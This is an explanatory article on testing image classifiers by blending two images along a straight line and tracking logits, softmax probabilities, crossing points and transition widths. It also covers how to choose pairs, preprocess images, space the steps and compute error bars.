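# Straight-line interpolation between images as a test of how a classifier's output changes

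## What the test does and the terms it uses

Straight-line interpolation between images is a way to test an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The tester chooses two pictures that get different labels, blends the first into the second in small steps, and runs the classifier on every blend to record how its output changes.

The test blends two images of the same size, such as a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog. A number α sets the mix, from all cat at α = 0 to all dog at α = 1. At α = 0.25, the picture is three parts cat to one part dog. The blending happens separately at every pixel. If the red value in the top left corner is 200 in the cat picture and 40 in the dog picture, the blended values are 200, 160, 120, 80 and 40 at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The cat fades out while the dog fades in, without either moving or changing shape,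 and the halfway image looks like a double exposure.

At each step the tester records the classifier's score and probability for every class, and the label with the highest score. The table gives invented numbers for a classifier with ten classes, one of which is "frog".

| α | What the blend looks like | Cat | Dog | Frog | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cat photograph | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Cat |
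| 0.25 | A cat with a faint dog over it | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Cat |
| 0.5 | Both animals at equal strength | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 | Frog |
| 0.75 | A dog with a faint cat over it | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | Dog |
| 1 | The dog photograph | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.00 | Dog |

The label changes twice, between α = 0.25 and 0.5 and again between 0.5 and 0.75. Each change is a crossing point, and five steps are too few to locate either one exactly. Neither photograph contains a frog, so "frog" is an intervening class, a label that belongs to neither end of the path. The cat probability falls almost entirely between α = 0.25 and 0.75.

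### Pictures as points, and what a classifier does with them

A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, starts from this description. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called pixel space. Every possible picture of this size is one point in that space, including those that look like television static. Much of the work on this test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of this size in ten classes.

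The distance between two pictures is then the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. This distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Li and colleagues show a photograph next to three altered copies that are all the same pixel distance from it, one with parts covered up, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted.

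A classifier turns a point in pixel space into a list of scores, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of class k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The lecture works through a case with three classes and logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by the total gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00.

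Confidence means the softmax probability of whichever class is under discussion. The word can mislead, because a classifier can be confident and wrong. In the same worked case, the picture is of a cat, but the classifier gives cat a probability of 0.13 and the wrong class 0.87. The softmax formula only converts scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so one has to check against data whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.87 are right 87% of the time.

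Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For the source class s (the label of the first picture) and the target class t (the label of the second), dividing one probability by the other gives

p_s / p_t = exp(z_s − z_t).

The difference z_s − z_t is the margin. It is positive when the classifier favours the source over the target, zero when the two are level, and negative when it favours the target. The margin also keeps changing when the probabilities barely change. With only two classes, a fall in the margin from 10 to 5 lowers the source probability from 0.99995 to about 0.993, which is too small a change to notice on a plot. This is a good reason to record the logits as well as the probabilities.

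The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which divides pixel space into regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, define the decision region for a label y in the standard way, as the set of all inputs x for which the classifier's prediction f(x) equals y. The cat region contains cat photographs, but also a vast number of points that no person would call a cat, because the classifier assigns every point to a class.

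A decision boundary is the surface where one region meets another. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) calls the points on it flip points. At a flip point, the softmax outputs of two classes are equal and no other class has a higher one. Equal outputs alone don't show that the label changes along a path. In the table above, the outputs for cat and dog must be equal somewhere between α = 0.5 and 0.75, but if the output for frog is still higher at that point, the margin passes through zero without a change of label.

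The simplest classifier in the Stanford lecture gives a baseline for what to expect along a path. It multiplies the pixel values by a table of weights W and adds a constant for each class, so the logits are Wx + b. Every logit then changes at a constant rate along a straight blend, and the boundaries between classes are flat. A path can pass through an intervening class, but it cannot return to a class it has left, because each class's region is convex (a straight line between two points in the region stays inside it). A neural network puts nonlinear functions between layers of this kind, so its boundaries can bend and a path can return to an earlier class, for example by going cat, dog, cat, dog. Finding out whether a particular path does this requires running the network.

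### The straight path, and why it is a line

Write x_s for the source image and x_t for the target image. The straight path is

x(α) = (1 − α)x_s + αx_t, with α running from 0 to 1.

The blend can also be written as x_s + α(x_t − x_s), which means starting at the source and going a fraction α of the way to the target. The path length is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and at α = 0.3 the blend has covered 30% of it. Each pixel value on the path lies between its values in the two original images, so no pixel is too bright or too dark to display. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, who use this formula, point out that α can also go below 0 or above 1, which extends the line beyond either image. Pixel values there can fall outside the displayable range.

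Pixel space is too large to sample densely. Even if each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture could take only two brightness levels, a grid covering the space would have 2^3072 points, a number 925 digits long. A line needs far fewer points. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, typically used 50 to 100 images per path. They worked with paths because dense samples over the whole space are unobtainable, while samples along a line give at least "glimpses" of the function that the network has learned. However, a line is a vanishingly small part of the space, and the network's output may change differently a short distance to one side.

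The approach draws heavily on research on expressivity, the study of how complicated a function a network can compute and how that depends on its depth and width. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, sent a circle of inputs through networks with random weights. The circle became more tangled from layer to layer when the weights were large and contracted when they were small. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, judged it intractable to measure a network's behaviour over its entire input space, and proposed following a curve between two inputs instead, which they called a "trajectory". Their first two examples are a straight line and a circular arc. They mainly measured how long the curve becomes as it passes through the layers.

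Much of that theory concerns untrained networks, for which class labels mean nothing. This test uses a trained classifier and a line between two real photographs, so it examines what that particular classifier does between those particular pictures.

### Questions the test can answer

The test can show where the label changes. A crossing at α = 0.8 means that the classifier keeps the source label until the blend is four fifths target. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plotted softmax scores along lines between CIFAR-10 photographs of ships and planes. They found that for most pairs, both images were far from the boundary and the line crossed it once. Multiple crossings were more common among test images than training images. Their network was small, with 12 layers and a test accuracy of 84%, and its input was 200 wavelet coefficients (a compressed description of the picture) instead of pixels. The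 wavelet transform is linear, so a straight blend of pixels is also a straight blend of coefficients, which limits the effect of this substitution. The bigger restriction is that the network had only two classes, so no third class could have appeared along the line.

The transition width measures how abruptly the output changes. It is the range of α over which the source probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Two classifiers with the same crossing point can behave very differently if one has a transition width of 0.02 and the other has a width of 0.5.

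With more than two classes, the test can also show which other labels appear between the two images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, counted a "miss" whenever a classifier gave a blend a label belonging to neither of its two source images. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at the same in-between points. One was trained in the ordary way, and the other was trained with the paper's method, on blended images with labels blended in the same proportion. The second network had fewer misses. This is unsurprising, because it was trained on this kind of image, and it is weak evidence that the network handles ordinary photographs any better, which the paper's test errors measure more directly. The comparison does show that a classifier's behaviour between images depends on training as well as on architecture.

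Researchers can compare classifiers by running the same path through each one, because differences between the curves then come from the classifiers alone. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did this with six models on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. They separated within-class paths, which join two images of the same class, from between-class paths, which join images of different classes. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate models had smoother outputs along within-class paths and more rapidly varying outputs along between-class paths. This is roughly what one would hope for from a classifier that has grouped its classes well, but the result is an average over many paths, and one can infer little from it about any single path.

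Most such measurements predate 2025 and concern convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. More recent work applies the method to models that output no class probabilities. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) concerns image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The experimenters made a few sparse edits to a white canvas, chosen so that the canvas's encoding was very similar to that of a target. They then blended the canvas into a real image of that target and recorded the similarity at each step. Similarity was high at both ends of the path but often dropped sharply in between before recovering, which comparing only the endpoints would have missed.

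The manifold hypothesis offers an explanation of why these in-between pictures are unusual inputs for a model. It holds that real images occupy only a thin, curved part of pixel space. In the version that Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues set out in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012), each natural class gathers near its own low-dimensional region (a manifold), and real images almost never occur between those regions. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, but *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that between 26 and 43 dimensions are enough to describe how such pictures vary. Such estimates are rough. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight estimators gave values from about 8 to 85 for the same set of handwritten 1s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, though even 85 is far below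 the 784 pixels in each image. A straight line between two points on a thin curved surface usually leaves the surface, much as a straight tunnel from London to Tokyo would leave the surface of the Earth. If the two classes sit on separate manifolds, any path between them must cross a gap. Bengio and colleagues saw the effect in blended faces, where a midpoint in raw pixels could have two overlapping mouths, although blending a face with its nearest neighbour in the collection caused no such visible trouble. A blend that has left the manifold is called an off-manifold input, and the classifier still returns a label and a confidence for it.

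## Choosing image pairs and building the path

The test produces a curve that looks just as orderly when the tester has chosen unrepresentative photographs or given the model the wrong pixel values. Most of the care therefore goes into choosing and preparing the images before blending them.

### Which images to join

CIFAR-10's ten classes form 45 class pairs, few enough to test them all. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500, so a study has to sample. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues drew 200 random image pairs for each CIFAR-10 class pair, for a total of 9,000 between-class paths. On ImageNet they drew 1,000 image pairs, with every class appearing in exactly two. These cover at most 0.2% of the class pairs. They can support conclusions about ImageNet on average, but not about a specific class pair such as beagles and foxhounds, which would need many image pairs from those two classes.

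The experimenter should use a random number generator to pick images from the test or validation set, because the network has already fitted its training images. Someone choosing by eye is likely to pick clear, typical photographs. Taking the first images on a list is reproducible but not random. Swaminathan and Akgün, who built surfaces between groups of four images with the same predicted label, used the first four images that each model assigned to that label. They therefore tested their six ImageNet models on different sets of images, and they give this as one reason not to attribute differences between the models to architecture.

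The model will misclassify some of the images. If it labels a cat photograph "fox", the cat probability may start near zero, and there is no change from cat to dog to locate. Keeping only correctly classified end images avoids this, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did so for their paths between ships. However, this leaves a sample of easier images and can remove many pairs. ResNet50, one of the ImageNet models that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used, has an accuracy of 76.1%, so if mistakes at the two ends are independent, it classifies both images correctly in only about 58% of random pairs. When comparing several models, the tester should keep the pairs that all of them classify correctly, so that every model runs on the same paths.

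Some studies select images by the label the model assigns, even if it is wrong. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* does this in its 2017 experiments on whether points in the same decision region are connected. The rule suits that question because the model's labels define its decision regions. For a test of what happens between two real classes, a sensible default is to report results for correctly classified pairs, with results for all pairs alongside.

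Results from more strictly filtered pairs need more caution. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) began with hand-selected images whose cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class) was around 0.0001 or lower, so the model gave the right class a probability of about 0.9999 or more. For a larger comparison, they drew seven pairs of images from each ImageNet class and dropped the two in each class whose images differed most in loss. That rule probably removed many pairs with one badly classified image, so the remaining 5,000 may look better connected than random pairs would.

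Paths between two images of the same class serve as a control. A blend of two cats is as much a double exposure as a blend of a cat and a dog, but the correct label stays the same along the path. Suppose the cat probability falls to 0.4 halfway between a cat and a dog. If it usually falls to 0.4 halfway between two cats as well, the drop probably comes mostly from the blending. The comparison is fairer when both kinds of path have similar lengths. Two ship images can be close together in pixel space just because both show the same blue sea, so the tester should compare the path lengths and match them if they differ.

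### Preparing the pixel values

Most classifiers do not take pixel values as a file stores them. A program first divides the values by 255, which puts them between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For channel c, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, this normalisation is

N(x)_c = (x_c − μ_c) / σ_c.

The tester can blend before or after this step and get the same result. Normalisation is an affine map, meaning a scaling plus a shift, and the two blending weights add up to 1:

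(1 − α)N(x_s) + αN(x_t) = [(1 − α)x_s + αx_t − μ] / σ = N((1 − α)x_s + αx_t).

The red values 200 and 40 become 0.784 and 0.157 after division by 255. Swaminathan and Akgün list a red mean of 0.5071 and a standard deviation of 0.2673 for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. With these constants, the two values normalise to 1.037 and −1.310, which average −0.137. Averaging the original values before normalising gives 120, or 0.471 after division by 255, which also normalises to −0.137.

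Normalising before or after the blend gives the same result when both images use the same constants. Some programs instead standardise each picture by its own mean and standard deviation, and then the order changes the result. Cropping to a fixed window and resizing with fixed weights are linear operations, so in exact arithmetic they can also come before or after the blend. In practice they come first because photographs vary in size. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues normalised all images, and cropped and resized the ImageNet ones, before building any path.

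Gamma correction is different, because it isn't affine. Image files in the common sRGB format store brightness on a curve that devotes more of the 256 levels to dark tones. Averaging the stored values of black (0) and white (255) gives about 128, which corresponds to only about 22% of white's intensity. Averaging the light itself gives half of white's intensity, which sRGB stores as about 188. A blend of stored values is therefore darker than a true double exposure. Either blend is reasonable to study. Classifiers normally train on stored values, so blending those gives the straight path x(α), while blending light gives a curve through the classifier's pixel space with the same two ends.

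Rounding also moves blends off the line. If a program saves each blend as an 8-bit picture, every value is rounded to one of 256 levels. Suppose two images have a root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared difference) of 0.3 per value on the 0-to-1 scale. That is about 77 levels, so each of 100 steps changes a typical value by 0.77 of a level. The rounding error is typically about 0.29 of a level, more than a third of a step. With 1,000 steps it would be nearly four steps, and neighbouring blends could be identical in places. Saving blends as JPEG files is worse, because the compression adds its own patterns. It is better to keep the blends as floating-point numbers and pass them straight to the model.

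Such small changes can alter the predicted label of an end image close to a decision boundary. Swaminathan and Akgün kept an image only if its predicted label stayed the same after the image was written to disk and read back. In one of their experiments with ResNet-50, this check left 135 of 160 groups of four images. A tester who has to store the end images should run the same check and count what it removes.

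Training programs often crop each picture at random and flip some left to right. If a program keeps these settings and draws a new crop for each blend, the picture shifts from step to step, and the curve mixes the effect of blending with the effect of shifting. Using one fixed crop for each end image solves this.

### Choosing the steps

On a single path, equal steps in α cover equal distances, but the same step in α covers more distance on a longer path. With 100 steps each, a path of length 20 has steps twice as long as a path of length 10.

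Path length increases substantially with image size. If the root-mean-square difference is r and each image holds n values, the path length is r√n. For r = 0.3, a 32×32 colour image has n = 3,072 and a path length of about 16.6, while a 224×224 one has n = 150,528 and a path length of about 116. Dividing each path into 100 steps gives step lengths of 0.17 and 1.16. The steps are seven times longer for the larger images only because those images have more pixels. Each pixel value typically changes by 0.003 per step at either size. Whether the longer steps are too coarse depends on how quickly the classifier's output changes. A simple check is to double the number of steps on a few dozen paths and see whether the results change.

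Fridovich-Keil and colleagues fixed the distance between neighbouring images instead, at 1 for CIFAR-10 and 7 for ImageNet, measured after normalisation. To convert such a distance into something visible, one can use a formula from Swaminathan and Akgün. For pictures H pixels high and W wide, it divides the normalised distance by

√(H·W·Σ_c (1 / (255σ_c))²),

which is the distance that results from changing every value by one grey level, a 255th of the full range. With the usual constants for the two collections, both step sizes come out at roughly one grey level per value. The steps of 1 and 7 are therefore about equally fine pixel by pixel, and for r = 0.3 they give roughly 65 to 75 steps on either collection.

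Using the same steps in α on every path makes it easier to average curves and compare crossing points, because every path then has readings at the same mixes. A constant distance between neighboring images suits measures of how fast the output varies per unit of distance. To keep that distance close to d without a shorter last step, the tester can divide the path length by d, round up, and use that many equal steps in α. A path with N steps has N + 1 images, counting both ends.

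The number of points sampled along the path varies a good deal between papers. Vrabel and colleagues used 250 steps for their 5,000 pairs and 1,000 points for individual demonstrations. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) used 100 evenly spaced values of α for a related test. They broke each image into waves with the Fourier transform and blended either the waves' strengths or their positions, so their intermediate images are not pixel blends, but the same sampling questions apply.

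| Study | Year | Images and models | Within-class paths | Between-class paths | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | 2021 | CIFAR-10, six convolutional networks | 200 per class (2,000) | 200 per pair of classes (9,000) | Distance of 1 after normalisation |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | 2021 | ImageNet, ten networks, including transformers | 50 per class (50,000) | 1,000 | Distance of 7 after normalisation |
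| Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues | 2022 | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, many networks | 5,000 and 7,000 random pairs, not split by class | (same pairs) | 100 values of α, Fourier blends |
| Vrabel and colleagues | 2024 | ImageNet, GoogLeNet (a convolutional network) | 5 per class (5,000) | None between unaltered photographs | 250 per path |

### Running the model

The model has to be in evaluation mode, which turns off behaviour meant only for training. In training mode, dropout switches off randomly chosen units, so the same blend would get different logits on each run. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network, and in training mode it uses averages over the images being processed together. If a program sends a whole path through as one batch in this mode, the output for each blend depends on all the others. In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses averages stored from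 training. Turning off gradient calculations, which programs often do to save memory, does not switch the model to evaluation mode.

Two checks catch most mistakes. The outputs at α = 0 and α = 1 should match those for the original photographs, and a blend should give the same logits whether it is run alone or in a batch, apart from tiny numerical differences. The program should store the logits for every class at every step, since the probabilities and labels can be computed from them.

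### How many paths, and how certain the average is

If every image appears in only one path, the ordinary formulas for error bars work well. Suppose an intervening class appears on 10% of the paths between cats and dogs. The standard error is about 2.1 percentage points with 200 pairs and about 4.2 with 50. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each class, so it is easy to choose 200 pairs without repeating an image.

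Reusing images produces many more paths, but they are no longer independent. Join every pair among 50 cat photographs and the result is 1,225 paths. A single photograph with a peculiar background affects all 49 paths that end on it. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, worked through the same problem in face recognition, where one person's photographs enter many comparisons. Applied to paths that join every pair among G images, their variance formula is

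Var(mean) = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1)).

Here V is the variance of one path's result, and C is the covariance between the results of two paths that share an image. The first term is the usual one, V divided by the number of paths. The second is close to 4C/G for large G, so it shrinks only as the number of images grows. If the results of two cat paths that share an image have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error for the 1,225 paths is about 4.5 times the usual estimate, and their mean is only as precise as the mean of about 61 independent paths.

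Ignoring the correlation between pairs that share a member makes results look far more certain than they are. In a simulation from *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression* (2023), outcomes for such pairs had a correlation of one third. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 42% of the time with 50 members and 29% with 200. Coverage got worse with more members because the number of pairs grew much faster than the number of members, so the intervals shrank too quickly.

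The CIFAR-10 paths of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reuse some images. Each class appears in nine class pairs with 200 paths each, so its 1,000 images must supply 1,800 path ends. The error bars are standard errors over paths, so they are probably somewhat too small. The effect should be much weaker than in an all-pairs design, because an image serves as an end less than twice on average. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary joined every pair of correctly classified test ships. Their percentages are exact for those ships, but a claim about other ship photographs would need error bars that account for the shared images. Swaminathan and Akgün built ten loops from only six images in each CIFAR-100 class, and they state that the loops are not independent samples.

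The remedy is to resample images, not paths. For paths between cats and dogs, the tester draws cat images at random with replacement, as many as the study had, and does the same for the dogs. The tester then weights each path by the number of times its cat was drawn multiplied by the number of times its dog was drawn. If cat A and dog E were each drawn twice, the path from A to E counts four times. A path drops out if either of its images was never drawn. The tester takes the weighted average, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and uses the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. This requires no further runs of the classifier. Fogliato and colleagues call this method the vertex bootstrap and also analyse a variant that gives each item a weight of 0 or 2 at random.

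Fogliato and colleagues show that an older method, the subsets bootstrap, which resamples the images at one end and keeps all of their paths, underestimates the variance when comparisons share members. When paths are within a class, resampling can draw an image twice and pair it with itself. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, leave out such self-pairs when they resample the stimuli in brain-activity experiments, and their simulations support the resulting error estimates. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) follows the same principle, comparing 38 language models in 703 pairs and resampling the models.

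When hardly any paths share an image, multiplying the two weights can overstate the variance by up to three times, and resampling whole paths is better. Resampling also fails for rare events. If none of the paths has an intervening class, every resample gives 0% and the interval has zero width. For rates near zero, Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval with its variance adjusted for the shared items. This is a standard interval for proportions that keeps a sensible width at such rates. Standard errors for pairs with common members can also be calculated with a formula. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) gives one whose estimates quickly approached the true values in simulations as the samples grew.

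To compare two classifiers, the tester should subtract one classifier's result from the other's on each path and resample those differences. Some image pairs are hard for both classifiers, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation. Separate error bars for each classifier would include it and could hide a real difference between them.

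## Reading the probability curve

Most published plots from this test show softmax probabilities against α. Part of the curve's shape comes from the softmax itself and would appear for almost any classifier. The easiest way to see which part is to start with logits that change at a constant rate.

### The curve from straight-line logits

*Right Direction, Wrong Step* (2026), which concerns language models, writes this case as z(α) = z₀ + αv. Here z₀ holds the logits at the start of the path, and v holds the amount by which each one changes. A linear classifier behaves in exactly this way. With only two classes, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_s) leaves a probability that depends on the margin m alone:

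p_s(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(α))).

The margin is a straight line in α, and this formula bends it into an S.

Suppose the margin is 8 − 12α. It reaches zero at the crossing point, α = 8/12 = 0.667. The margin is the logarithm of the odds on the source, so a source probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a margin of ln 9 = 2.197, and a probability of 0.1 corresponds to a margin of −2.197. The margin equals 2.197 at α = 0.484 and −2.197 at α = 0.850. The transition width is the difference, 0.366.

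The ends of the S are flat because the slope of the probability is p_s(1 − p_s) times the slope of the margin, and p_s(1 − p_s) is close to zero when p_s is near 0 or 1. The margin falls by 12 per unit of α at both the crossing point and the source photograph. The probability falls by 0.25 × 12 = 3 per unit of α at the crossing point, but by only 0.004 at the source photograph, where p_s is 0.9997. A third of the way along the path, the margin has halved from 8 to 4, while the probability has only fallen to 0.982.

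If m₀ is the margin at the source photograph and m₁ the margin at the target photograph, the same algebra gives

crossing point = m₀ / (m₀ − m₁),

transition width = 4.394 / (m₀ − m₁),

where 4.394 is twice ln 9. Both formulas need only the classifier's output on the two original photographs. A tester can therefore predict the curve before running a single blend and then look for places where the real one departs from the prediction. In the example, the crossing comes late because the margin starts at 8 and ends at only −4. No special treatment of the blends is involved.

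Many deep networks are linear only in pieces. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* that a network with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) divides pixel space into many small regions and computes a linear function in each. Along a straight path, each logit's graph is therefore a chain of straight segments. The formulas above hold exactly within one segment, and their error over the whole path depends on how much the slope changes between segments.

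### Logit scale, calibration and what to plot

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the label, because the largest logit stays the largest. The table shows this for the worked example.

| Logits | Margin | Crossing point | Source probability reaches 0.9 at | Source probability reaches 0.1 at | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 4 − 6α | 0.667 | 0.300 | Never | None |
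| As given | 8 − 12α | 0.667 | 0.484 | 0.850 | 0.366 |
| Doubled | 16 − 24α | 0.667 | 0.575 | 0.758 | 0.183 |

Doubling the logits halves the transition width. Halving the logits leaves the source probability at 0.12 even on the target photograph, so the curve never falls to 0.1 and has no transition width. The three classifiers in the table agree on the label of every blend, but a plot of their probabilities would make one look more certain than another.

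Real classifiers can differ in this way. *BUMP* (2026), which interpolates between models rather than images, compares two ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10. One network's logits are roughly the other's multiplied by a constant. The match is not exact, because one network is more accurate and rescaling the logits would not change accuracy. Still, if both networks were run on the same image path, most crossing points should nearly coincide, but the transitions would differ in width.

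Calibration deliberately changes the scale of the logits. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of held-out photographs. If there are two classes and the logits change linearly along the path, this multiplies the transition width by T, provided that the probability still reaches 0.9 and 0.1. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, so T is usually above 1 and calibration makes transitions wider. It is reasonable to calibrate two classifiers before comparing their widths, because this makes the comparison easier. But Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, stress that temperature scaling does not correct confidence on inputs unlike the training data, and most blends are unlike that data.

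Akhavan Attar and colleagues also show that softmax probabilities can be nearly equal for images with very different logits. They ran two CIFAR-100 pictures through a ResNet-56, which gave its predicted class a probability of 1.0 on one and 0.998 on the other. The first prediction was correct, but the true class of the second picture ranked 27th. As an alternative measure, they used the negative free energy, ln Σ exp(z_k), which nearly equals the largest logit when one class dominates. It was 32.49 for the first picture and 14.08 for the second, although both would lie on the same plateau in a probability plot. This measure can't replace the margin, however, because adding 10 to every logit raises the negative free energy by 10 without changing any probability or label.

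A lemma in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026) bounds this flattening, known as saturation. If one class's logit leads every other by at least Δ, then the other K − 1 classes share a probability of at most (K − 1)e^(−Δ), and the leading probability responds to a small change in any other logit at a rate of at most e^(−Δ). For a lead of 8 and ten classes, the others share at most 0.003. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the limit is 0.34, so the leading probability can be noticeably below 1 even with the same lead. Saturation also produces jumps in probability without any sudden change in the logits. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), where the horizontal axis is the training step, a steadily growing gap between logits can leave the probabilities flat for a long stretch before they rise sharply.

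Measuring the probability instead of the margin can even move the transition. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, tested this for diffusion models, which make pictures by starting from noise and removing it gradually. Khilar ran a classifier on CIFAR-10 images at many noise levels and recorded the log-odds between two classes (the margin). For cats and dogs, the values form a single hump at high noise and separate into two as the noise falls. The transition is the noise level at which the second hump appears. Replacing the log-odds z with tanh(z/2) moved every transition, by a median factor of 4.5. Since tanh(z/2) equals 2p − 1, where p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the pairwise probability, this replacement amounts to switching from the margin to the probability. The order in which the class pairs separated was far more stable. On either scale, it had a rank correlation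 of 0.73 to 0.88 with a direct measurement, which restarted the generation many times from a half-finished picture and counted the classes that came out.

Khilar's study varies the noise level, not the position on a path between two images, and tracks how a whole population of values splits, so the factor of 4.5 does not apply here. With two classes, the crossing point is the same on a margin plot and a probability plot, because a margin of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. The point of greatest change can differ. Suppose the margin falls from 30 to 6 between α = 0.2 and 0.3, then declines steadily to −6 at α = 1. On a margin plot, the steepest change is at about 0.25. On a probability plot, that fall takes the source class only from 1.000 to 0.998, which is too small to see, and the only visible change is centred on 0.65. Both plots are correct, which is a good reason to print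 the margin, or the leading logits, directly beneath the probabilities.

### Adding a third class

A third class can have the highest probability partway between two images even when every logit changes linearly, so its appearance alone doesn't show that the network does something odd there. For example, suppose the source logit is 10 − 10α, the target logit is 10α, and a third class has a constant logit of 6. The source class leads until α = 0.4, where its logit has fallen to 6. The third class then leads until α = 0.6, where the target logit has risen to 6 and the target class takes over. At the midpoint the source, target and third-class logits are 5, 5 and 6, which give probabilities of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58.

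The third class led in this example because the other two logits were both below its own, not because its own rose. On the source photograph it was the runner-up, with a probability of 0.018, low enough to overlook. Had its logit been 4, it would never have won. The classifier's confidence in it also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling them all leaves the third class in front over the same stretch, from 0.4 to 0.6, but raises its peak probability from 0.58 to 0.79.

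A third class also changes the transition width. The source probability now falls from 0.9 at α = 0.179 to 0.1 at α = 0.566, a width of 0.387, compared with 0.220 without the third class. The source loses probability first to the third class and then to the target, so a wide transition can mean that several classes have substantial probability, even when the margin between source and target falls steeply.

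*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes the same mechanism in trained models. It uses a language model and CLIP, which matches pictures with text, and moves in a straight line between two inputs' internal representations just before the softmax. Near the midpoint, probability shifted from outputs specific to one input to outputs compatible with both. In a classifier, a label like "fox" could gain probability between a cat photograph and a dog photograph if it has moderate support from both.

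Straight-line logits do impose one strict limit, whatever the number of classes. The logarithm of a class's probability is

ln p_k(α) = z_k(α) − ln Σ_j exp(z_j(α)).

The first term is a straight line. The second, before subtraction, curves upwards or is straight, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of straight lines is convex. The difference therefore curves downwards or is straight, so it has at most one peak, and no class's probability can fall and then rise again. A tester who sees any class do so in a plot can conclude from the probabilities alone that the logits are not straight lines.

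### What real curves show beyond the baseline

Plateaus are common and usually uninformative, because saturation can keep the probability nearly constant while the margin changes steadily. They are more informative when the margin is flat too. Balasubramanian and colleagues searched for pictures that look like one class but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to another. One of the resulting pictures resembles a Scottish terrier, but the network classified it as a goose. Along straight paths from source photographs to such pictures, the source-class confidence averaged 0.96. Because these end images came from a deliberate search, they don't show how often ordinary pairs behave like this, but they do show that a plateau can cover an entire path while the picture changes from one animal to another.

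If the margin changed linearly, the crossing would fall at m₀/(m₀ − m₁), so an early or late crossing should be judged against that value. A crossing at 0.85 is unremarkable if the formula gives 0.85. If it gives 0.667, the margin has stayed positive for longer than a straight line would. The source photograph may have strong contrast and stay visible under the target, the classifier may rely on a texture that survives blending, or the overlay may spoil whatever feature the classifier uses to recognise the target. Blending the same source with many targets can help narrow down the cause. If the crossing is later than predicted with nearly all of them, the cause probably lies in the source photograph.

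Several crossings are stronger evidence, at least with only two classes, because a linear margin crosses zero at most once. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary printed six curves from their ship-and-plane network: a typical one with a single crossing and five chosen because they were atypical. Those five prove that such curves exist, but the selection exaggerates how common they are. The size of the margin's swings between crossings also matters. If the margin moves back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1, the label changes several times but each change means little, whereas a swing from 5 to −5 and back shows that the classifier strongly favored one class, then the other, then the first again.

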